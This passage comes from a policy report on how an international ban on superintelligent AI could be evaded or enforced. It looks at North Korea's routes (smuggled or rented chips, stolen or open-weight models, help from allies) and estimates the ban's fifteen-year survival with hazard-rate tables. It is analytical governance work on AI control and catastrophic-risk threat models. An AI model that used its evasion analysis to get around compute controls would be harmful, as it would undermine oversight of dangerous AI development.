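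Chips are also the main obstacle at 10²⁷ FLOP, and a much bigger one. A one-year run would take 80,000 H100s, about 12% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. China's authorities often ignored the smuggling. Money is the next constraint. Electricity is less of a constraint than North Korea's blackouts suggest, because the government can decide who gets it.

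Larger clusters also require more expertise. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would be interrupted about every two days, and a cluster of 80,000 about every 40 minutes. A small team could handle the smaller cluster's interruptions by hand, but the larger cluster would need software that finds faults and restarts the work automatically, and engineers who have run very large clusters. There is no public evidence that North Korea has either.

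Exceeding MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP wouldn't give North Korea advanced AI. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about four times as much compute, so Fountain of Wisdom's developers would probably get a worse model if they trained their own the same way with 10²⁴ FLOP. North Korea would gain more from post-training an open-weight model, for which MIRI's limit is 10²³ FLOP. Eight H100s, which cost about $240,000, could do that much computation in a year. They wouldn't have enough memory for the largest open-weight models, so the project would need a smaller model or a few more servers.

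North Korea has far too little money to match the world's leading AI developers. In *AI 2040*, a secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents has about a thirtieth of a leading company's compute, which implies the company has about 15 million. North Korea's 80,000 would be about half a percent of that. The chips alone needed to close the gap would cost about $450 billion, roughly fourteen times the country's annual economic output.

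A ban would stop the leading AI developers from moving further ahead, while falling compute needs would bring more capable models within North Korea's reach. If a dangerous model needed 10²⁷ FLOP when a ban began in 2028 and the requirement fell by a factor of three each year, by 2035 North Korea could train it on the $60 million site in about two weeks. If limits on research slowed the fall to a factor of 1.5 each year, training on the same site would still take about 17 months in 2038, even if no chips failed. A site with 10,000 H100s could then train the model in less than two months. That larger site would cost about $600 million at normal prices, less than a third of what North Korea's hackers stole in 2025.

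## Whether enforcement could stop North Korea

A poor state could obtain a prohibited AI without building its own data centre. It could rent chips abroad, steal a finished model, modify one that anyone can download, or get help from a richer ally. The table compares these routes with chip smuggling, assuming that the United States and China both enforce the ban.

| Route | What it could yield | Whom North Korea would depend on | Main control | Effect of a ban |
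|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Freedom to train whatever the chips can handle | Sellers and smugglers, mostly in China | Chip register, border checks | Could stop tens of thousands of chips, but not a hundred |
| Rented compute | A lot of compute for a few months | Foreign data centres | Checks on what declared data centres do | Mostly closes the route |
| Stolen model | A finished model for little money | Poor security at an AI company | The company's security | Leaves existing models at risk, but no new ones |
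| Open-weight model | A model somewhat behind the best | Nobody, once it has the file | Limits on post-training | Leaves the route open |
| Help from Russia or China | Any of the above, on a larger scale | Moscow or Beijing | The ally's own membership of the ban | Depends on the ally |

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling gives North Korea the most freedom, because nobody else can monitor or switch off the chips it owns. How well controls work depends on how many chips it needs. A five-year training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 21,000 H100s. Smuggling that many would leave a noticeable gap in a shared chip register and require many people to keep quiet. Reaching MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year would take 80 H100s, which fit into ten servers. One corrupt seller could supply them, and North Korea may already have that many.

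Renting chips costs less at first than buying them. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Hyuk Kim warned in a 2024 study for 38 North, reported by TechSpot, that North Korea could use Western cloud services. North Koreans already get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, so checking customers' names might not keep them out.

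A ban would add checks on what customers run. Under MIRI's agreement, training runs above 10²² FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a false name wouldn't help a customer get a prohibited run approved. Renting computing power would be more useful to North Korea under *A Narrow Path* or Aguirre's proposal, because they require a licence only from 10²⁵ FLOP.

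### Stolen and downloaded models

If North Korea stole a trained model, it would avoid the whole cost of training one. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model's parameters can easily copy them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The article describes RAND's five-level security scale, whose highest level should withstand spy agencies with a thousand or more staff. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said nobody yet had a reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure its parameters were safe.

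If the FBI is right that North Korea carried out the Binance theft, North Korean hackers can break into a large company. Stealing a model is a different task, and it would be harder to reverse, because nobody can freeze a copied file the way companies and governments froze almost half of the stolen cryptocurrency.

A ban would make theft less rewarding because companies would stop training better models. They would also have years to improve the security of the models they already had. But they would still be running those models for customers, so hackers could still steal them. If a country that had joined the ban secretly trained a better model, North Korea might steal that too.

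Open-weight models are even easier to obtain. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and concede that governments can't stop people from using the ones whose weights are public. Their agreement relies on its post-training limit to prevent large modifications, but North Korea could exceed that limit with eight H100s, and no inspector would be there to notice. A ban could stop new releases, so a lot depends on how good the best open-weight models are when the ban begins.

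### What Russia and China could add

In June 2024 Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un signed a partnership treaty and promised to work together on regulating the internet and AI. Experts quoted in NK News' *Restricted access* thought the two countries could develop AI tools jointly. No large joint training project is publicly known. Russia makes no advanced AI chips and wants to keep the ones it can import, so it might more easily offer engineers, electricity or data centre space than chips.

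China could supply North Korea with tens of thousands of chips. It could also do more than any other country to stop North Korea, since it accounts for more than nine-tenths of the country's recorded trade and supplies most of its oil. China has never used that power fully, because it has worried more about North Korea collapsing than about it having nuclear weapons.

China might treat a North Korean AI project differently from North Korea's nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that nobody controlled would endanger China as much as the United States, whereas North Korea's bombs are not aimed at China. Under a ban, China would also have accepted costly limits on its own companies to prevent such a system. Yet Chinese leaders could accept that the danger is real and still think a small North Korean project too primitive to be worth a crisis on their border.

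Russia is a harder case because it might not join. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states, but Russia depends less on either than most countries do. Outside the ban, it would be more dangerous than North Korea because it has more engineers, more electricity and a far larger nuclear arsenal. It could also let North Korean researchers work on its territory.

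### What MIRI's agreement provides against outsiders

Members of MIRI's agreement would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any state outside it. They would need authorisation to sell other advanced chips to outsiders. The agreement counts a chip as advanced if it is made with roughly 2011's technology or better, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. These rules would change little legally for North Korea, because UN sanctions have prohibited selling it computers and other electronics since 2017. The important changes would be that a register would show when chips go missing and China would have a stronger interest in finding them.

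The agreement doesn't prevent outsiders from renting monitored chips or using existing models online, though Scher and colleagues note that members could prohibit both. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a looser "Secure Chips Agreement", which would restrict large exports of advanced chips to countries that don't meet an international agency's safety rules. That might work for a high threshold, but a limit as low as MIRI's requires controlling small quantities too.

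If denial fails, MIRI's agreement allows "protective actions". Any member with credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to try, may sabotage that state's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A member that acts must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not use the attack to change the government or take territory. Other members promise not to retaliate.

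North Korea would have made no such promise. The agreement also presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Training a model on ten servers in Pyongyang could therefore be legal grounds for an air strike, even though the model would probably be worse than DeepSeek-R1.

The agreement would avoid one problem that weakened sanctions on North Korea, Russia's veto in the Security Council, because Russia would at first have no seat on the Executive Council MIRI proposes. The United States and China could each block the council's decisions, but a member could take protective action without a decision and have it reviewed afterwards. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives the council fifteen members and lets it decide most questions by majority. Russia and China would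 both have seats, but they couldn't block a decision by themselves.

### Whether a coalition needs every country

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the agreement, argues that a coalition can stop outsiders from building superintelligence if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. It cites North Korea as a good example of how the world can deal with a country that seeks dangerous technology, because most of the world imposed crippling sanctions. But North Korea got nuclear weapons anyway. The United States Studies Centre's *International efforts to end North Korea’s nuclear weapons program have failed* says governments never used the full force of economic sanctions, so a united coalition might do better.

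The team's strongest premise is that no outsider could reproduce the supply chain for advanced chips if the United States, China and their allies all joined the coalition. This is almost certainly true of North Korea for the whole fifteen years, since even China, with far more money and engineers, remains years behind TSMC. The premise would no longer matter if China left the ban, because North Korea could then buy Chinese chips.

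The team also expects outsiders' chips to wear out. They will, but falling compute needs could more than make up for the loss. Suppose that 10% of North Korea's remaining chips fail each year, while the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 1.5. The capacity of its surviving chips to train that model still grows each year by a factor of

0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35.

After fifteen years, only about a fifth of the chips still work, but they can train the model 90 times as fast as the full set could at the start. Wear helps the coalition only if the compute needed to train the model falls by less than a factor of 1.11 a year. The team concedes that better algorithms could cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, though it thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to achieve this. A fifteen-year ban might give North Korea enough time for that research.

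The ban also depends on members being able to stop their citizens from helping outsiders. The agreement would prohibit funding, teaching or supplying banned research anywhere, but the team admits that even a few researchers who moved abroad could make a large difference. Few leading researchers would choose to live in Pyongyang, so emigration to North Korea is a smaller risk than emigration to a rich state outside the ban. But foreigners may help North Korea without meaning to. 38 North found that North Korean researchers' co-authors included people at the University of Detroit Mercy and at George Mason University's campus in South Korea, despite the UN's restrictions on scientific cooperation.

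The coalition's inspections and economic penalties would work badly against North Korea. Inspectors can demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only in member states. One proposed penalty is refusing to import AI services from outsiders, but North Korea sells almost none openly. Apart from its trade with China, it also has less trade left to lose than other countries. The argument for a coalition is therefore strong when a project needs tens of thousands of chips but weak when it needs a few hundred.

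An outsider could also damage the ban without finishing an advanced AI system. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that international law sometimes lets states leave a treaty when circumstances change fundamentally, and thinks a non-member with a realistic chance of overtaking the members is a likely example. He recommends a notice period of only four months for withdrawal, because companies have built large data centres in four to twelve months and members would need time to stay ahead. MIRI's agreement requires twelve months' notice. Under either rule, an alarming intelligence report about North Korea could give Washington or Beijing a reason to leave, even if the report was wrong.

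### Chips compared with uranium

North Korea needs outsiders much more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, so its nuclear history is a poor guide to how easily it could build AI. It can't make advanced chips, whereas it could mine its own uranium and probably make most of its centrifuge parts once Khan's network had helped it start enriching.

| | Enriching uranium | Training a large AI model |
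|---|---|---|
| Main material | Uranium from North Korea's own mines | Imported chips |
| If imports stop | Production can continue | Chips fail and nobody can replace them |
| Power for a small project | About 100 kW for one bomb's worth a year | 80 to 160 kW for 10²⁴ FLOP in a year |
| Power for a large project | A few MW | 80 to 160 MW for 10²⁷ FLOP in a year |
| Physical traces | Uranium particles | Heat and electricity use, as at any data centre |
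| Product | Metal that North Korea has to make again for every bomb | A file that anyone who has it can copy |

The centrifuge figures, which are rough estimates, suggest that a project at MIRI's limit could be about as small as a minimal enrichment plant, and it would leave no uranium particles. A project of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about a thousand times as much power and need constant imports of spare parts, so other governments would have more chances to find it and cut off its supplies.

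Enforcement would be much less useful after North Korea had trained a dangerous AI model than after it had built a nuclear bomb. Each bomb needs fresh uranium or plutonium, so destroying a plant limits how many more North Korea can build. Once it had trained a model, it could store copies anywhere, and bombing the data centre would no longer remove the danger. Other governments would have to act before training finished, when they would know least about what the model could do.

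### Whether anyone would risk an attack

When Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, neither country could answer with nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 60 warheads, as well as artillery near Seoul. An attack on a North Korean data centre would still save lives on average if

d × N > r × W,

where d is how much the attack reduces the probability of human extinction, N is the world's population, r is the probability that the attack causes a war, and W is the number of people that war would kill. Suppose that an attack has a 20% chance of starting a war that kills 5 million people. The expected cost is a million lives, so the attack would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 8,000.

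These numbers are invented, and no government decides on war this way. South Koreans would bear most of the risk and would want a say in the decision. But the calculation shows that nuclear weapons wouldn't necessarily protect a North Korean superintelligence project from governments that took the danger seriously. A government would have a strong case for attacking if it thought that the project had a 1% chance of killing everyone and that an attack would stop the project.

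By the same reasoning, attacking a small project would be reckless, because a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP by today's methods adds almost nothing to the risk of extinction. The threat of force is therefore credible only against a large project or one that uses a dangerous new method, and intelligence services might not recognise such a method in time. Cyberattacks are less risky, but the United States reportedly tried to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme that way and failed.

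### Whether North Korea would want superintelligence

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that no leader who understood superintelligence would want to build it, because it would kill everyone, including its makers. North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons against its enemies, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as evidence that its leaders don't seek their own destruction.

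The comparison with nuclear weapons supports Yudkowsky and Soares less than it seems to. North Korea built the bomb because it could deter attacks without using it. Kim might expect to keep a superintelligence as a deterrent too, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think that building one would itself be fatal. He would hold back for their reason only if he believed that nobody could control it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some leaders may not believe this. They say a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, though they think those odds are badly wrong. But Scher and colleagues, who share their general view, report that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Kim could accept that estimate and still gamble, especially if he expected to be overthrown otherwise. The ban might even encourage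 him, since it would show that the great powers thought superintelligence extraordinarily powerful.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Kim Jong Un would fear a coalition that included the United States, China and Russia and had promised to use force. North Korea has defied American threats before, but it has never faced all three countries together. If China threatened to cut off its oil, Kim would have to weigh an uncertain AI project against an immediate danger to his rule.

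North Korea's government also has reasons to be cautious about AI. It doesn't let its new chatbot answer questions about politics, and it might be just as unwilling to trust an AI it couldn't control. It mostly seems to want AI for hacking, weapons and surveillance, and existing models may be good enough for those. It could start a prohibited project mainly to be paid to stop, as it was with its nuclear program in 1994. Offering it aid and AI services to join the ban might cost less than confronting it, though inspectors would still struggle to confirm that it wasn't hiding a small computing cluster.

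### What enforcement could prevent

Enforcement almost certainly couldn't stop North Korea from exceeding MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the project would need so few chips and so little power, and nobody would start a war over it. The best protection is that North Korea would gain little by training a model worse than one it could download. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to enforce, and would stay so for years, because better algorithms don't reduce the number of chips needed to perform a given number of FLOP. North Korea would probably fail to reach it unless China helped or stopped enforcing the ban.

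Enforcement probably couldn't keep the abilities of today's best models from North Korea either, because open-weight models that good will probably be available before a ban that starts in 2028. North Korea would find it harder to train an equivalent model itself. If that takes 10²⁷ FLOP now, a site with 1,000 H100s could do it in a year once the compute needed had fallen about 80-fold. That reduction would take four years if the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, or eleven years if it fell by a factor of 1.5.

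Enforcement has a much better chance of stopping North Korea from building superintelligence first. As long as that takes tens of thousands of chips, a coalition that includes China could probably cut off the supply without bombing anything. If a thousand chips became enough, the coalition couldn't rely on a register or satellites to stop the project, and a threat of force would help only if someone found the site. Even then, North Korea would be unlikely to come first, because many richer states and companies, including members of the ban that had decided to cheat, could use the same methods.

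## Estimating the probability that a ban lasts fifteen years

Even a ban that kept chips out of North Korea would fail if Washington or Beijing abandoned it, so an overall estimate has to combine several risks. The simplest way is to give each one a hazard rate, the probability that something still intact at the start of a year fails during that year. If the rate is h every year, the chance of lasting fifteen years is

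(1 − h)¹⁵.

| Yearly risk | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 46% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 21% |

A ban has an even chance of lasting fifteen years if the risk of it ending in any given year is about 4.5%. Small differences in that yearly risk matter a great deal. If the risk were 5%, the ban would probably end within fifteen years, even though a government could be 95% sure at any point that it would survive another year.

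### Yearly risks in the historical record

The ten earlier agreements give a starting rate for each test. The ranges in the last column come from the 95% intervals for the original counts.

| Test | Share that passed at 15 years | Implied yearly risk | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal survival | 80% | 1.5% | 0.2% to 5% |
| Compliance | 30% | 8% | 3% to 16% |
| Prevention | 20% | 10% | 4% to 21% |

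Ignoring the small violations raises the compliance score to 70%, which implies a yearly risk of 2.4%. The 2.4% figure is the better starting point for an AI ban, because the compliance test covers only large prohibited projects.

Another method of estimating legal survival uses more of the record by dividing the number of agreements that ended by the total number of years all of them were in force. Four of the ten agreements ended, and the ten were in force for about 356 years in total, so the rate is 1.1% a year. But those four were the great-power agreements, the closest precedents for an AI ban. They lasted 89 years in total, which gives a rate of 4.5% a year, or about an even chance of lasting fifteen years. With only four endings, the true rate for this group could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. Choosing a group after seeing how its members fared can also exaggerate the risk.

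### Adjusting the rates for AI

A ban could fail in four main ways. The table gives a low, middle and high yearly risk of each failure under three kinds of ban. The first ban has only a compute threshold, enforced by chip tracking and inspections. The second adds limits on research, and the third also halts the production of AI chips. These rates are judgements made for this estimate, not measurements.

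| Way of failing | Threshold alone | With research limits | With a production halt too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States or China leaves | 2%, 4%, 8% | 2%, 5%, 10% | 3%, 6%, 12% |
| A member carries out a large secret project | 1%, 2%, 5% | 1%, 2.5%, 6% | 1%, 2%, 5% |
| Someone builds superintelligence on computers too few to monitor | 2%, 6%, 12% | 0.5%, 2%, 6% | 0.3%, 1.5%, 5% |
| An outsider builds it with a large cluster | 0.2%, 1%, 3% | 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% | 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% |

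The middle estimates of the risk that a main power leaves stay close to the great-power rate of 4.5% because there is no good way to measure the effects that would raise or lower it. Fear of superintelligence would make both governments more eager to stay than they were in most earlier treaties, while AI's commercial value and growing doubt about the danger would make them less eager. The estimates rise with the strictness of the ban because a stricter ban requires its members to give up more.

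Our estimate of the risk of secret projects starts from the 2.4% in the historical record. An AI ban would have much better inspections than the Biological Weapons Convention, but a country that cheated successfully might gain much more. Limits on research add more rules that could be broken, and a small research team is easy to hide. A halt to chip production makes cheating harder, since inspectors would only have to confirm that the chipmaking machines were idle.

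Falling compute needs are the greatest danger to a compute threshold without research limits, even if limits on compute slow the fall somewhat. A middle estimate of the risk is 6% a year, which gives a 60% chance that someone builds the banned AI this way within fifteen years. With research limits, the middle estimate is 2% a year, or 26% over fifteen years. The lower estimate assumes that research limits usually keep progress near or below the critical rate of 1.6 times a year, and nobody has tested whether they would.

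The last row covers states outside the ban that still need tens of thousands of chips. North Korea would probably fail to get that many without Chinese help, so most of this risk comes from richer states, especially Russia if it refused to join.

### Combining the risks

The ban's legal survival depends only on the first row, while compliance depends on the first two, because a government that has left is no longer bound by the rules.

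Estimating the probability of prevention requires two more assumptions. One is that a large secret project has a one in five chance of producing superintelligence, because most would be too slow or be discovered first. The other is how long it would take to build the first superintelligence after the ban collapsed. The estimate uses two years under a threshold alone, three with research limits and six with a production halt, which would leave the racers with old chips and idle factories. If the ban collapses too late for a race to finish within the fifteen years, the estimate therefore doesn't count the collapse as a failure of prevention.

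For a threshold with research limits, the middle rates give

0.95¹² × 0.995¹⁵ × 0.98¹⁵ × 0.995¹⁵ ≈ 34%.

The four factors are the chances that neither main power leaves in the first twelve years, that no secret project succeeds, that nobody succeeds with unmonitored computers, and that no outsider succeeds with a large cluster. The next table rounds all results to the nearest 5%. The range in brackets runs between the result with every risk at its high value and the result with every risk at its low value.

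| Test | Threshold alone | With research limits | With a production halt too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal survival | 55% (30% to 75%) | 45% (20% to 75%) | 40% (15% to 65%) |
| Compliance | 40% (15% to 65%) | 30% (10% to 65%) | 30% (5% to 55%) |
| Prevention | 20% (5% to 55%) | 35% (5% to 70%) | 40% (10% to 70%) |

On these figures, a ban has roughly an even chance of remaining law and a smaller chance of preventing superintelligence. The ranges are so wide that only large differences are meaningful. The gap between 35% and 40% is well within the error of the inputs, but the gap between 20% and 35% reflects a real advantage of restricting research, if the restrictions work.

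Stricter bans are harder to keep but do more while they last. A ban that only sets a threshold is the most likely to stay legally in force but the least likely to prevent the AI it targets, because the United States and China could comply for fifteen years while better methods made the threshold useless. Under the strictest ban, prevention is about as likely as legal survival, partly because in some cases a government would leave too late for anyone to build that AI before the fifteen years ended.

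The estimate counts every ending as a failure of legal survival, which is slightly unfair. If researchers learned in the tenth year how to build superintelligence safely, and both governments agreed to lift the ban, few people would call that a failure. Finke distinguishes governments that end an agreement because it has achieved its purpose from those that leave before then. None of the earlier treaties he surveyed states conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had succeeded.

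### The assumptions that move the result most

The next table starts from the 34% chance of prevention under a threshold with research limits and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Favourable value | Unfavourable value |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk that a main power leaves | 2%: 50% | 10%: 18% |
| Yearly risk from unmonitored computers | 0.5%: 43% | 6%: 18% |
| Length of the race after a collapse | 8 years: 44% | 1 year: 31% |
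| Yearly risk from an outsider with a large cluster | 0.1%: 36% | 2%: 27% |
| Yearly risk of a large secret project | 1%: 36% | 6%: 31% |

The chance that Washington or Beijing leaves the ban affects the estimate most, followed by how fast compute needs fall. If the ban relies on a threshold alone, the order reverses. Raising the risk posed by unmonitored computers from its low value to its high value then cuts the chance of prevention from 35% to 7%. The same change to the risk of departure cuts it from 25% to 11%.

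Secret projects matter less here than the public debate suggests, but this assumes they have a one in five chance of success. Gan gives a reason to doubt that figure. In his model, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to deter a rational government, because a government that was caught would lose the benefits of the pause. A government that cheated anyway would then have a 68% chance of overtaking the paused leader before anyone responded. Using 68% instead of one in five would lower the chance of prevention from 34% to 29%, but 68% is probably too high, because overtaking a paused leader is much easier than building superintelligence.

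The table leaves out a larger uncertainty, which is how long an unrestricted race would take to reach superintelligence. The calculation assumes a few years. Kokotajlo might choose an even shorter time, since his median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Someone who doubts that current methods lead to superintelligence would choose a much longer time. If there were a 20% chance that nobody could build it before 2043 even without a ban, the chance of passing the prevention test would rise from 34% to 47%, but the increase would not be due to the ban.

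### Risks that rise and fall together

Multiplying the risks treats them as independent, but they aren't, because a government that discovers another member's secret project could leave the ban. Suppose members start large secret projects at the middle rate of 2.5% a year, others soon discover half of them, and half of those discoveries end the ban. That adds about 0.6 percentage points to the yearly risk of departure and lowers the chance that the ban legally survives from 46% to 42%.

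Falling compute needs could have a similar effect before anyone builds dangerous AI. If American officials believed that a few hundred chips would soon be enough to build it, they might see no point in staying in a ban that could restrain only large projects. The departure would then appear in the first row of the risk table, although its cause, falling compute needs, is in the third.

A shared cause can also make a ban more likely to last than the average yearly risk implies. Suppose leaders are equally likely to stay frightened of AI, with a 2% yearly risk that one of their countries leaves the ban, or to lose interest, with a risk of 8%. A constant risk at the average of 5% would give the ban a 46% chance of lasting fifteen years. But its chance is 74% in the first case and 29% in the second, which average to 51%. The outcome would depend heavily on whether both governments still took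 the danger seriously, which observers could probably see after a few years.

### Risks that change over time

The yearly risk is unlikely to stay constant. The next table compares three paths that each average 5%. In the first, the risk rises in equal steps from 1% in the first year to 9% in the fifteenth. In the third, it falls from 9% to 1%.

| Path of the yearly risk | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 15 years | Chance of reaching year 15 after surviving 5 years |
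|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from 1% to 9% | 90% | 69% | 46% | 51% |
| Constant at 5% | 77% | 60% | 46% | 60% |
| Falling from 9% to 1% | 66% | 51% | 46% | 69% |

The fifteen-year result is the same for all three, but five quiet years would mean something different in each. Early success is a good sign if institutions become established and officials get used to inspections, but it is only weak evidence about the second decade if the risk is rising.

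For an AI ban, the two largest risks seem more likely to rise over time. The risk from falling compute needs is close to zero at first and grows as those needs approach what unmonitored chips can supply. The other would probably grow as the memory of whatever frightened governments into signing fades. None of the four great-power agreements ended in its first ten years, which fits a rising risk, although four cases are too few to establish a pattern. The risk from secret projects, however, is probably highest at the start, when governments could have hidden chips in advance and inspectors would still lack reliable methods for checking data centres that keep running.

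Gan's model is the most precise case that the risk of a ban collapsing rises over time. In the model, compute grows until monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. In his illustrative example, the pause can last about 19 months, or 25.5 if both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and can verify it. If monitoring costs twice as much as he assumes, the pause isn't worth joining. A halt to chip production would stop compute from growing, which is one reason to expect the strictest ban to be better at preventing AI development, even though more governments might want to leave it.

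A fixed term would concentrate the risk in the year it expired. If a ban with a 5% risk of ending each year also had to be renewed after ten years, and governments had a 70% chance of renewing it, its chance of lasting fifteen years would fall from 46% to 32%. Finke warns that companies expecting a ban to lapse could spend the years before preparing for a race, and that everyone who wanted it to end would know when to lobby. He still favours a fixed first period, during which a new international organisation would work out the conditions for lifting the limits. His proposal would suit governments that can't agree on those conditions at the start, but only if failing to agree on them later didn't end the ban automatically.

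### Published forecasts

No published forecast seems to estimate the chance that an AI ban, once in force, would last fifteen years. The closest ones are about whether governments will reach any agreement at all.

The forecasting site Metaculus has asked two similar questions. A July 2025 copy of *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) showed a 19% chance that both countries would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. A January 2025 copy of *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, which asked about signing such a treaty, showed higher chances of 35% before 2030, 59% before 2035 and 71% before 2040, but only 19 forecasters took part.

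Dividing 40% by 71% does not show that 56% of signed treaties would survive, because the copies are six months apart, different people may have answered, and part of the gap could come from treaties that governments sign but never ratify. Both questions would also count an agreement that only monitored AI, which is far less than a ban. The forecasts suggest that a binding agreement is far from certain, even with fifteen years to negotiate one. All the survival estimates above apply only if governments first bring a ban into force.

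The AI Futures Project's figures are about Plan A, which, unlike a strict ban, is meant to end in superintelligence. They include a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, as 80,000 Hours reports. That figure would count catastrophes that happen while the deal is in force and leave out collapses that don't lead to catastrophe, so it isn't the chance that the deal collapses.

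The scenario also gives a less than 10% chance that a secret Chinese project stays hidden and advances fast enough to win, according to a passage a reader quoted in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog. The one in five chance used here is higher because a strict ban would keep permitted AI systems from advancing, so a slow secret project would have less to catch up with. Another comment on the blog describes Plan A as a bet that several years of safety research are worth having even though China will cheat a little and eventually leave. A similar argument applies to a strict ban, since one that failed in its ninth year would still have gained nine years.

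Astral Codex Ten gives no probabilities but ranks the dangers of going slowly, with the collapse of the deal first, hidden chips second, and better chips and algorithms third. This report also ranks collapse first but puts falling compute needs ahead of hidden chips, because a strict ban would last longer than Plan A's pause and give better methods more time to accumulate. The blog cites two precedents, the START treaties, which limited nuclear arms for a few decades, and the 2015 agreement with Iran, which it says barely lasted two years. It concludes that governments should get what they want from a deal "within a decade or two", and fifteen years is the middle of that range.

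Scher and colleagues are confident that their agreement's rules would work, but they are not expressing confidence about how long two rival governments would keep them. Friedman doubts whether Washington and Beijing could accept the same terms, and that doubt also applies to whether a ban would last. Signing a ban wouldn't settle who should keep the technological lead, and either government could reopen that dispute in any of the next fifteen years.
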